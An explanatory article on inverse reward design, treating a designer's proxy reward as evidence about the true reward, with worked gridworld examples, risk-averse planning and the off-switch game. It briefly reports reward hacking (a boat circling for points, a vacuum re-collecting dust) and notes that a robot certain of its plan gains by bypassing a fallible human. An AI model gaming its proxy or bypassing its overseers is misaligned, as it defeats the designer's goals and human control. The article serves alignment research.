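# When a Designed Reward Is Good Enough to Learn From: How Reward-Uncertainty Methods Depend on the Proxy

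## Proxy rewards and the idea of treating them as evidence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by collecting numerical reward. Usually a designer writes a reward function, a formula that gives each situation a number, and the agent searches for behaviour that maximises the total reward. The designer's goal is nearly always more complicated than the formula. The function that would fully express that goal is called the *true reward*, and the stand-in that the designer writes, or that a model learns from data, is called the *proxy reward*, or proxy.

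An agent that optimises a proxy reward very well can do things the designer never wanted. One response is to use reward-uncertainty methods, in which the agent considers a range of possible true rewards and treats the proxy as evidence about which one is right. How much this helps depends on how informative the proxy is about the true reward.

### States, policies and features

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (such as a robot's possible positions), a set of actions (such as moving north, south, east or west), a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions of policy, return and optimal policy. A *policy* is the agent's probability of choosing each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of rewards over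 time, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return.

Giving every state its own number gets tedious, so designers often describe states by *features*, measurable properties such as "this tile is grass", and put a weight on each. If φ(ξ) counts the features along a route ξ and w lists the weights, a reward *linear in the features* is just w·φ(ξ): multiply each count by its weight and add up. Suppose that reaching a target earns 10, each dirt tile costs 1 and each grass tile costs 3. A route over four dirt tiles and one grass tile to the target scores 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. (These numbers, and the ones built on them below, are only for illustration.)

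Three papers give different reasons why designers don't simply write down the true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats it as too complex to codify exactly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) says that people could in principle specify their own preferences, but that with almost no time to do it they are unsure which specification is right. It calls this "specification uncertainty". In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the designer knows the true reward only implicitly. In all three accounts, the agent never observes the true reward.

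The *training environment* is the one the designer had in mind, or tested in, when writing the proxy. The *test environment* is where the agent later has to work, and it may contain things the training environment lacked. A proxy is *misspecified* in an environment if the behaviour that maximises it earns less true reward there than the best possible behaviour. So a proxy that works well in one environment can be misspecified in another.

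### Alice's robot

The standard illustration comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to travel reliably to a target. She expects it to encounter grass lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise those and writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass where possible. This works in the settings she considered, but then the robot encounters lava. The terrain classifier has never had lava as an input, so its output is meaningless, the reward computed from that output is arbitrary, and the robot may well drive into the lava.

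A single omission can make the proxy fail, even if the robot has a working lava detector. Suppose Alice's formula has no lava term, which amounts to a weight of zero. The short route to the target crosses two dirt tiles and two lava tiles, while the detour crosses eight dirt tiles. The proxy scores the short route at 10 − 2 − 0 = 8 and the detour at 10 − 8 = 2, so a robot that takes the proxy literally goes through the lava. Because the formula subtracts 1 for each dirt tile and nothing for lava, it favors lava over dirt. If the true weight on lava is −100, the short route's true score is 10 − 2 − 200 = −192.

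Alice could have added a lava term only if she had thought of lava. Asking designers to penalise every possible misbehaviour doesn't solve this problem, because the problem arises when they fail to foresee one.

### The written reward as an observation

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the agent treat Alice's reward function as an observation about what she wants, made in the context of the training environment, rather than as the definition of what she wants. Their central assumption is that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to high true reward *in training*. It does not cover other environments.

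There was no lava in training, so a version of Alice's reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced exactly the same driving as the one she wrote, and she could not have noticed the difference. The agent should therefore treat both versions as equally likely, even though only one appears in the code. Changing the weight on grass, however, would have changed the robot's routes in training, and Alice would have seen worse driving, so the proxy is evidence about how much she minds grass. The robot ends up fairly sure about grass and quite unsure about lava, as it should.

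*Inverse reward design* (IRD) infers a distribution over true rewards from the proxy and the training environment. The candidate rewards the agent can consider form its *hypothesis space*, and the probabilities it assigns them after seeing the proxy are its *posterior*. An older, related method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from watching somebody act, while IRD infers it from a reward function that somebody wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compare IRD to how people understand speech. Listeners learn more than a sentence's literal meaning by considering why the speaker chose it. For example, a listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

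### Why averaging throws the uncertainty away

Once the agent has a posterior, the obvious next step, choosing the behaviour with the highest expected reward, defeats the purpose.

Suppose the robot thinks the weight for lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The short route then scores −12, 8 or 28, which averages to 8, the same as the literal robot's figure. The detour still scores 2, so the robot drives into the lava. If the outer two weights were −10,000 and +10,000 instead, the robot would be much less certain about lava, but the average would still be 8 and the robot would make the same decision as if it had no doubts.

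The policy that is best on average over the candidate rewards is also the best policy for their mean, because expected return is linear in the rewards. A policy and the transition rule together determine how often the agent will visit each state. The policy's expected return is therefore a weighted sum of the state rewards, with weights that do not depend on the rewards. Averaging that sum over the candidates gives the same result as replacing each reward with its mean, so every policy has the same expected return in both cases. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for processes with finitely many states, and Schwarzer and colleagues extended the proof to continuous state spaces with bounded returns.

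Under the theorem, inference can still change behaviour by moving the posterior mean, which need not equal the proxy. If the robot's candidates for lava were only −10 and 0, the mean weight would be −5, the short route would average −2, and even an averaging robot would take the detour. But this caution comes from a lopsided set of candidates, which somebody had to supply beforehand. The width of the posterior, which reflects the robot's lack of information about lava, has no effect.

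*The Off-Switch Game*, an earlier paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), points out a condition on this result. Replacing a distribution over rewards with its mean is safe only if the agent cannot learn any more about its reward. A designer can therefore make the uncertainty matter either by having the agent do something other than maximise the average or by letting it learn more before it commits itself.

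### Planning cautiously, asking, deferring

*Risk-averse planning* takes the first approach. The agent picks the behaviour that does best under the worst, or nearly the worst, candidate reward. With the three lava weights above, the short route scores −12 in the worst case and the detour scores 2, so the robot takes the detour. Taking a minimum is not a linear operation, so the argument about means no longer applies.

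Some gentler planners maximise the average over only the worst slice of candidates (the conditional value at risk). *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites this use as one reason to want a posterior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) penalises spread directly, and includes a small example close to Alice's problem. An agent knows the reward of every tile in a gridworld except one, which lies on a short cut to the goal. It watches a single expert demonstration that is consistent with the short cut being either good or bad. When it plans with the mean reward, the agent values the short cut at 8.0 and the way round at 5.2, so it takes the short cut. When it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the short cut's value drops to 2.7 and the agent goes round. This is one toy example, built to be readable,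 and the agent learned from a demonstration, with no written proxy. However, the posterior is the same both times, so the example does isolate the effect of penalising spread.

A robot that avoids unfamiliar things will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. They also describe a subtler problem, that worst-case planning needs a reference point. Adding a constant to every option's value under one candidate reward function doesn't affect the choice of an agent that maximises the average, but it can change a worst-case planner's choice. Suppose the designer happens to encode the features so that one of two actions has all zeros. That action scores exactly 0 under every candidate, so the planner chooses the other action only if every candidate gives it a positive score. If the encoding gave the other action all zeros instead, that action would have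 the advantage. The cautious choice would then depend on an arbitrary convention, so the planner has to measure rewards against something sensible, such as staying put or the feature counts that the proxy produced in training.

The second use is asking questions. Suppose Alice can tell the robot the lava weight before it sets off. If the answer is −10, the robot takes the detour and scores 2; if it is 0 or +10, the robot takes the short route and scores 8 or 28. That averages about 12.7, against 8 for setting off without asking, so asking gains about 4.7 points, minus any penalty for interrupting Alice. The score improves because the robot can choose a route for each candidate weight instead of committing to one route for all of them. The robot can also use the posterior to decide what to ask about. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes this point for demonstrations: uncertainty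 is high in regions without any, so those are the places to gather more data.

The third use is to defer the final decision to a person. In the off-switch game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to allow or block it. Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows whether the plan is good and blocks it only when it is bad, waiting is worth 7 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

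The advantage of deferring to a human disappears when the robot has no uncertainty. A robot certain that its plan is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting for a rational human, and if the human sometimes errs, it does better to bypass them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the human is only boundedly rational, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone. Uncertainty is not sufficient, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler, where the car should not let its passenger switch it off.

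### Two meanings of "good proxy"

All three uses start from a posterior, and in IRD the posterior comes from the proxy. So the proxy has to be good in some sense, and the literature uses at least two senses of "good".

One is numerical. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the reward gap as the proxy minus the true reward for a given state and action, and scores a policy by the average size of that gap over the states and actions it visits. An argument in Schwarzer and colleagues implies that if the size of the gap is less than δ in every state, a policy that is optimal for either reward loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) under the other. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the loss is at most 2.

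In the other, behavioural sense, a proxy is good if optimising it produces good behaviour in the training environment. IRD relies on this sense, which is far easier to check because Alice can watch her robot drive but can't compute the proxy's gap to a function that nobody has written down.

The two can come apart completely. Multiply every weight in a perfect reward by a thousand and the numerical gap becomes enormous, yet the best policy stays the same, since, as Ramachandran and Amir note, rescaling a reward does not affect which policy is optimal. In the other direction, Alice's proxy might match the true reward exactly on every tile of the training environment and still be wrong by 100 on each tile of lava. An average gap computed over her training routes would be zero. (Correlation with the true reward is a third yardstick; it ignores scale but still depends on which states one measures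 it over.)

### Three cases

How much the agent can learn from a proxy reward depends on the kind of proxy, and three cases need separate treatment.

In the first case, the proxy worked in training but omits something that training did not include. This is Alice's case and the one IRD was designed for. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designers wrote its reward for clear weather. The central assumption, that the designer chose a proxy that behaves well in training, is true here, and the agent has to work out where the proxy stops being informative.

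In the second case, the proxy already produced bad behaviour in training. Two common examples of *reward hacking*, scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the true reward, can take this form. A vacuum cleaner ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect it again, and a boat in a racing game circles in place picking up points and never finishes the race. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the boat's problem as a version of the first case, in which earning points and winning go together while the designer is working and diverge only later. But if circling already earned the most points on the training course, the proxy's best behaviour was bad even there, and an agent that assumes the proxy led to good behaviour in training is wrong.

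In the third, the proxy is unrelated to the goal. Alice might load the wrong file and give her robot weights that a colleague wrote for a lawnmower. Those weights carry no information about Alice, so the robot would do best to ignore them and rely on its prior assumptions. But it has no obvious way to detect the mistake, because the file contains an ordinary list of weights for grass and dirt.

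## What an agent can infer from a proxy that worked in training

Alice's reward function worked on her training course but left out lava. To infer what she wanted, the robot needs to know how likely she was to write this proxy for each true reward she might have had in mind. Bayes' rule then turns those likelihoods into a posterior over true rewards. Inverse reward design (IRD) is mostly a proposal for the likelihood.

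### The likelihood of a proxy

The proposal bases its formula on the central assumption of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (their Assumption 1), that designers tend to choose proxies that do well in training.

Take a proxy with weights w̃ and let the robot plan with it on the training course. Its behaviour there has certain average feature counts, φ̃, such as four dirt tiles, one grass tile and one target. (They are averages because the designer in the model expects a slightly noisy robot, which picks a route with a probability that grows exponentially with the route's proxy reward.) Now take a candidate w for the true weights. Because reward is linear in the features, the behaviour's expected true reward under that candidate is w·φ̃, and the likelihood of the proxy is

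P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃).

The parameter β is the *designer competence*. With β = 1, the designer is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to choose a proxy whose training behaviour earns one more point of true reward, and 7.4 times as likely if it earns two more. With β = 0, she chooses proxies uniformly at random. As β approaches infinity, she chooses only proxies whose training behaviour earns the most true reward.

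*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the exponential form from the assumption that a person, on average, picks an option within some margin of the best. If that is all we know about her, the distribution that adds no further assumptions (the one with maximum entropy) is exponential, and a wider margin means a lower β. The paper also shows that the same formula covers many other kinds of evidence, including demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, and a person switching the robot off. Each kind needs a set of options the person could have chosen and a rule that maps each option to robot behaviour. For a written reward, the options are all the rewards the designer might have written, and the rule is to run the planner in the training environment.

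### The posterior and its awkward constant

Bayes' rule gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the prior, the probability the robot gave candidate w before it saw the proxy. The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w·φ̃ᵥ) over every proxy v that Alice could have written, where φ̃ᵥ denotes the feature counts that v produces in training.

The inference goes wrong without Z(w). Every sensible route on Alice's course ends at the target, so a candidate that values the target at 110 instead of 10 adds 100 points to all of them. Without Z(w), that candidate would look overwhelmingly likely whatever Alice wrote. With Z(w), the extra 100 points appear in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so they cancel, leaving a comparison between the behaviour of Alice's proxy and that of the proxies she passed over. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally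 that adding a fixed vector to all the feature counts leaves the posterior unchanged.

Z(w) is very slow to compute because it sums over all possible proxies, and the robot must solve a planning problem for each one. With ten features and ten possible weights for each, there are ten billion proxies, so at a millisecond per plan the sum would take nearly four months. Statisticians call this kind of likelihood *doubly intractable*.

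The robot can reduce the computation in two ways. The behaviour that a proxy produces in training does not depend on the candidate w, so the robot can plan once for each proxy, store the routes and rescore them for every candidate, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* does. The robot can also sum over a random sample of proxies, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do. They found that it helped to include w itself in the sample, since someone who wants w can hardly do better than to write down w. If the sample contains only proxies that do badly by w, the sum is too small and w seems better supported than it is.

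Their other approximation changes what the robot sums over. It replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes, raised to the power β:

Z(w) ≈ (sum over all routes ξ of exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β.

The result is the same posterior that inverse reinforcement learning would produce from β expert demonstrations, each with feature counts φ̃. The robot works out how Alice's proxy would make it drive in training, then infers her reward as if she had demonstrated that drive β times. β is larger when the robot assumes she is more competent.

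### Only the behaviour counts

Alice's weights affect the posterior only through φ̃. The prior does not contain them, and Z(w) is computed over all possible proxies, so it does not depend on which one she wrote. Two proxies that make the robot drive the same way on the training course therefore carry the same information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a proxy as "merely a statement about what behavior is good in the training environment".

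Suppose Alice thought of lava and gave it a weight of −100, but never tested it. Under IRD's model, the robot would be as unsure about lava as if she had forgotten it, because IRD discards any part of the designer's reward that made no difference in training. This is right for weights the designer never thought about, but it wastes information when she chose a weight deliberately.

These inferences work only if the agent accounts for the training environment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* uses a simpler model, in which the proxy is independent of the environment once the true reward is fixed. In that model, a weight of 0 on lava gives the same evidence about the true reward whether Alice tested the robot on lava or never saw any, so the robot cannot tell which of her weights to trust.

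An agent can also fail to learn the value of a feature that was present in training. In the running example of *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Alice writes a reward for an assistant that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (overnight) flight. She adjusts her formula until the assistant correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, but she never gives red-eye flights any weight. The $6 alternative is a red-eye with a stopover, and her penalty for stopovers is enough to rule it out. Her proxy is therefore evidence only that the nonstop flight was the best on offer. The assistant later buys a red-eye flight, which her formula does not penalize.

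The remedy in that paper is to restrict Alice's options. The assistant offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops, one leading to the $6 red-eye flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Her choice between these two second-best flights reveals a preference that the best flight could not. When a perfectly competent designer picks one proxy out of ten, she gives one of ten possible answers. A series of pairwise choices can reveal her full ranking of the ten, which has about 3.6 million possible orders. But according to the paper, the method cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, as lava is from Alice's course.

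The designer needs new environments for that. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) extends the likelihood to a set of environments by summing the true reward that the proxy earns in each one before taking the exponential. The robot treats the current proxy as a substitute for the true reward only in the environments tested so far. It then proposes that the designer look next at the environment it expects to reduce its uncertainty most.

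A robot can infer more from a successful proxy in some environments than in others. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* defines the *feasible rewards set* of an environment as all the reward functions that produce the desired behaviour there. When the set is large, almost any reward function the designer writes will work, so the robot can infer very little from her success. When the set is small, a proxy that works is harder to find but much more likely to be close to the true reward.

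### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration and come from none of the papers.

Alice's training course has two routes to the target, one over dirt and one over grass, and the same number of proxies lead the robot along each. She writes a proxy that leads it over the dirt. The robot initially assigns probability 1/2 to grass being bad, which would make the dirt route truly worth 2 points more, and 1/2 to grass being good, which would make the grass route worth 2 points more. In this example, β is 1.

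If grass is bad, proxies that lead to dirt are e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as proxies that lead to grass, so Alice had a 7.4/8.4 = 0.88 chance of writing one that leads to dirt. If grass is good, she had a 0.12 chance of writing one that leads to dirt. The robot's belief that grass is bad therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88.

The robot also starts with even odds that lava is harmful. Neither training route contains lava, so Alice was equally likely to write this proxy whether or not lava is harmful. As long as the prior does not link lava to grass, the belief stays at 0.5. The robot later meets a short cut over lava that is worth +1 if lava is harmless and −10 if it is harmful, while the safe way round is worth 0. A planner that guards against the worst candidate compares −10 with 0 and goes round, which is the behaviour IRD is designed to produce.

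Suppose instead that the training course did contain the lava short cut, again with equally many proxies leading each way, and that Alice's proxy led the robot through it. She had a 0.73 chance of writing such a proxy if lava is harmless, and a chance of about 0.000045 if it is harmful. The robot's probability that lava is harmful therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.00006. If lava is actually harmful and Alice wasn't paying attention, the robot has done the arithmetic correctly but become almost certain of a falsehood.

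How far the belief falls depends on β:

| Designer competence β | Belief that grass is bad, after the proxy took the dirt | Belief that lava is harmful, if training had no lava | Belief that lava is harmful, if the proxy led through lava in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.00006 |

With these rewards, even a robot that maximises average reward avoids lava as long as the probability it assigns to lava being harmful stays above 1/11, or about 0.09. It would go round the lava at β = 0.1 and drive into it at β = 0.3. At β = 0, Alice's mistake would not mislead the robot, but it would also have learned nothing about grass.

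In this example, the approximation with imaginary demonstrations gives the same answers as the exact formula at β = 1. At β = 0.1, with lava in training, it underestimates the belief in harm, giving 0.28 instead of 0.34.

The inference also depends on the assumption that equally many proxies lead to dirt and to grass. In the earlier choice between dirt and grass at β = 1, if three proxies lead to dirt for every one that leads to grass, Alice could easily have chosen a dirt proxy by accident, so the belief that grass is bad rises only to 0.77. With three grass proxies for every dirt proxy, it would rise to 0.94. This is again an effect of the feasible rewards set, because success is stronger evidence when fewer of the proxies in that set succeed.

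### Setting β

Everything in the table follows from β, a parameter that somebody has to choose. Its value is meaningful only relative to the scale of the true reward, because the two appear only as a product. If the reward is measured in cents instead of dollars, β must be one hundredth as large to represent the same level of designer competence.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, study what happens when a robot assumes the wrong β. They prove that the robot's belief becomes more concentrated as its assumed β rises, and that if the person made a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially with the assumed β. In the lava example, the proxy's route falls 10 points short of the best one if lava is harmful, so the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−10β). In their simulations, overestimating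 β did more damage than underestimating it, and they advise designers who lack a good estimate to err on the low side. *Active Inverse Reward Design* similarly reports that, in practice, too low a value makes learning inefficient and a high one can lead to overfitting.

This advice needs a qualification for IRD, because Ghosal and colleagues worked with demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops rather than written rewards, and they scored each robot by how well it did when it planned with the *mean* of its posterior. A low β does more harm to a robot that plans for the worst case. At β = 0.1 the robot still gives a probability of 0.45 to grass being good and dirt being bad, although Alice's proxy was right about both. If it guards against every candidate reward with that much probability, it will hesitate over terrain that she tested thoroughly.

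Measuring β is better. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known reward, asked for feedback as if they wanted that reward, and fitted β to the answers. They repeated this for four rewards, asking for feedback five times on each. Another option is to leave β uncertain. If the robot assigns equal probability to 0.1 and 1 in the lava example, its belief in harm falls only to about 0.18, rather than to 0.00006, because it can now attribute the route through lava to a careless designer.

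### What has to be true

The robot's useful conclusion that it knows about grass but not lava depends on several conditions, and the robot can't tell from the proxy alone whether they hold.

The inference requires that the proxy produced near-optimal behaviour in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer is approximately optimal at the reward design problem, and the version of the example with lava on the course shows what happens when she isn't. Someone who watched the training runs may know that they went badly, but the formula can only represent that knowledge as a lower β.

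Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not expect good results from IRD if the prior gives no probability to "(a reasonable approximation to) the true reward function". In their example, a gridworld robot receives terrain as colour values. Grass is green, lava is red and the target is yellow. Yellow light is red plus green, so if the reward has just one weight for each colour channel, the target's reward must equal lava's plus grass's. No candidate reward can then make lava and grass both bad and the target good, so inference cannot recover a true reward that does.

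The robot must also have a correct record of what the designer tested, because an error in it can turn the safe version of the example into the dangerous one. Suppose the log of Alice's training course lists a patch of lava that was never there. The robot will calculate that her proxy would have led through it, assume that she saw this and approved, and conclude that lava is harmless.

The agent can also be wrong about which rewards the designer could have written. Jeon and colleagues warn that with an implicit set of options, "since it is not explicitly observed, we may get it wrong". *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys the expensive peanuts because she never noticed the cheap ones, which leads a robot to infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the paper's worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite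 of the truth.

Then there is β, which has to be roughly right for the person and the task.

Finally, errors must be independent. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* multiplies the likelihoods of proxies written for different environments, which is valid only if each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment. In the dirt-and-grass example, five independent proxies would raise the belief that grass is bad to 0.99995. But if Alice wrote one proxy and pasted it into the other four files, the belief should stay at 0.88. The robot also becomes overconfident if Alice carries a misunderstanding from one environment to the next, because it counts the misunderstanding as new evidence each time. He and Dragan make the same independence assumption about successive revisions of a reward, which seems doubtful because people usually revise a reward by editing the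 last draft. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their single error model "encodes some implicit assumptions about the nature and likelihood of errors", including independence, and leave systematic biases to future work.

### Choosing a route under the worst candidate

Even a correct posterior helps only if the planner uses the probabilities it assigns to the candidate rewards. Literal worst-case planning ignores them, which makes the inference useless. With a finite β, no candidate's probability is ever exactly zero, so a planner that takes the minimum over all candidates guards against lava just as strictly when the probability that it is harmful is 0.00006 as when it is 0.5.

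Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of candidate weights from the posterior and plan for the worst one in the set. A candidate's probability now matters, because unlikely candidates are seldom drawn. In the example without lava in training, lava is harmful under half of the candidates, and a set of twenty would include none of these about once in a million times. In the example where the proxy led through lava, at β = 1, even a set of a thousand includes a harmful-lava candidate only about 6% of the time, so the cautious planner nearly always drives into the lava.

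A planner can also weigh the average return against the worst cases. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) balances expected return against conditional value at risk, with a parameter that sets how much risk the user will accept, and names IRD as a natural extension. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.05 to lava being harmful. The short cut then averages +0.45 over all candidates but −4.5 over the worst tenth. A planner goes round the lava unless it puts more than about 91% of the weight on the overall average.

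The planner also has to choose whether to judge a whole route by the single candidate reward function that scores it lowest, or to use the lowest-scoring candidate separately at each step and add up the scores.

Suppose a direct route crosses one tile of mud and one of sand, both unfamiliar. One candidate reward gives a penalty of 5 for mud and none for sand, and the other does the reverse. A detour has a penalty of 7 under both. If the robot evaluates the direct route as a whole, the penalty is 5 under either candidate, so it takes that route. If it instead assumes the worst at each step, it counts 5 for the mud and another 5 for the sand, so it takes the detour, even though neither candidate penalizes both terrains.

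Although this looks like a mistake, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the stepwise version substantially more robust, which they attribute to the sampling. Suppose a route crosses ten unfamiliar terrains, each independently bad with probability one half. The chance that at least one of twenty sampled candidates makes all ten bad is about 2%. The stepwise planner needs only one sample in which each terrain is bad, and it can be a different sample for each terrain. Twenty samples will almost certainly supply these, so the planner's extra pessimism makes up for the small sample.

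The stepwise version is also easier to compute. The wider literature on robust planning calls the corresponding assumption *rectangularity*, meaning that the uncertainty about each state is independent of the uncertainty about every other. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes independent uncertainty for each state and action as common practice, and calls planning without rectangularity "very unwieldy". Standard planning methods calculate the value of one state at a time from the values of its neighbours, which doesn't work when the worst case ties distant states together.

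Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) show in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that when the uncertainty set is not rectangular, the standard method returns the answer for the smallest rectangular set that contains it. With many states, that set can be far larger than the real one, so the planner guards against combinations of rewards that nobody thinks possible. They argue that rectangularity has no justification beyond computation, and give the example of a self-driving car so cautious that it never approaches its destination.

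They also find that the coupled problem is manageable when only the reward is uncertain. Over all reward functions within a distance α of a best guess, a policy's worst-case return is its return under the best guess minus α times a measure of how concentrated its *occupancy measure* is (the distribution of states and actions it visits). The robust policy therefore spreads its visits out. The IRD posterior is useful because it distinguishes dirt that Alice tested all week from lava that she never saw, which a plain distance of this kind does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that linear programming can solve the whole-route version for a finite set of candidates drawn from that posterior.

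Worst-case planning needs a reference point, which the example supplied by scoring the safe way round as 0. In general, the planner subtracts the reference's feature counts from the route's and scores the difference, w·(φ(ξ) − φ_ref), so uncertainty about a feature's weight matters only to the extent that the route and the reference differ in that feature.

Suppose every route on the training course crossed exactly four dirt tiles. Alice's weight on dirt never affected the robot's choice, so the posterior remains very uncertain about it. If the reference is standing still at the start, a new route over four dirt tiles carries all of that uncertainty, and the robot may refuse to move. If the reference is the average behaviour in training, the four tiles cancel out and the route looks completely safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a third option, which compares each route with all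 the other available routes under the same candidate reward. This roughly corrects for how much reward that candidate offers overall.

In their internal comparison, training behaviour was the best reference. They suspect this is because their test maps resembled the training map, so the robot could usually find a route like one it already knew. They expect the best reference to vary with the situation. Where there is no familiar route, standing still could well be the better default.

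*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) uses a human demonstrator as the reference. Its agent imitates the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and departs from the demonstration where the posterior gives a high probability that something else is better, so it can outperform the demonstrator.

With any of these choices, the robot still avoids the pot of gold along with the lava. If a feature was absent in training, its posterior is the same as its prior, so if the prior treats features alike, the robot has identical beliefs about both. Whether avoiding both is worthwhile depends on how often unfamiliar things are harmful and how harmful they are. A proxy written for a course without unfamiliar things gives no information about either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to solve this problem.

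## What the inference concludes when its assumptions are false

When one of the assumptions behind inverse reward design (IRD) is false, the agent may end up unsure what its designer wants, or it may end up confident in the wrong reward. The second outcome is worse, because an unsure agent can still plan cautiously, ask the designer a question or wait for her approval, while a confident one has no reason to do any of these.

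Some doubt can remain even when every assumption holds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when a perfectly rational person takes an action that is best under two goals, an observer's belief in the true goal can stay below 1. Suppose the observer starts with even odds, and the action is the only best one under the true goal but one of two tied for best under the other. The observer's belief in the true goal then rises only to 2/3. A cautious planner can cope with this ordinary ambiguity, but false assumptions are often worse.

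### When no candidate is true

Suppose Alice wants her robot to keep to the dirt in dry weather and to the grass in wet weather, when the dirt turns to mud. (The numbers are again invented.) The robot's features don't include the weather, so it considers only two candidate rewards, one in which dirt is always better by 2 points and one in which grass is always better by 2 points. Alice writes a new proxy on each of a hundred training days. Seventy days are dry, so seventy proxies lead the robot over the dirt and thirty lead it over the grass.

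With a designer competence β of 1, each dirt proxy multiplies the odds in favour of dirt by e² ≈ 7.4, and each grass proxy divides them by the same amount. After ten proxies, seven of them for dirt, the odds are about 3,000 to 1. After all hundred, they are e⁸⁰ (about 5.5 × 10³⁴) to 1. The robot is practically certain that dirt is always better, although this is false when it rains.

This happens because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. The log odds in favor of the candidate that predicts the data better grow, on average, in proportion to the amount of data, and they grow faster when its advantage is larger. The posterior therefore concentrates on the candidate that fits best, even if it fits badly, and more data makes the agent surer of it.

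An even split between the two kinds of proxy doesn't reliably leave the robot uncertain either. If it rained on about half the days, chance would still typically put one kind ahead by about eight after a hundred proxies, which gives odds of roughly nine million to one. The robot would be nearly certain of one falsehood, and a few months later it might be nearly certain of the opposite falsehood.

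Steinhardt and Evans give an example from inverse reinforcement learning. A woman has nine days to finish a tedious task. She cares about finishing it but puts it off until the last day. Their first model falsely assumes that she acts optimally apart from random noise, and it infers the amount of noise along with her reward. After she has relaxed for six days, the model assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does the work, the model's estimate of how much she cares rises to only slightly above its starting value, because the model can fit the whole sequence only if her actions are very random. A second model, which also allows for hyperbolic discounting (giving too much weight to the immediate future), never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

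Good predictions don't rule out this kind of error. In another of their examples, somebody spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong may predict fewer days correctly. An agent that selects models by accuracy could therefore choose the one with the wrong reward.

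### Why the agent can't learn the irrationality too

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an agent can't use a person's behaviour alone to learn both her reward and how she falls short of rationality.

They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and so contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects them, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the observed behaviour. Watching for longer doesn't help, since the result holds even if the agent knows exactly what the person would do in every state. They also cite an earlier theorem that if the agent can't narrow down the reward, then for any policy it follows, some possible reward makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

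Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation, and find that this preference makes the problem worse. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way, or that she is perfectly rational and wants to perform exactly the actions she performs. For any sensible explanation, there is also another of nearly the same length in which she wants the exact opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

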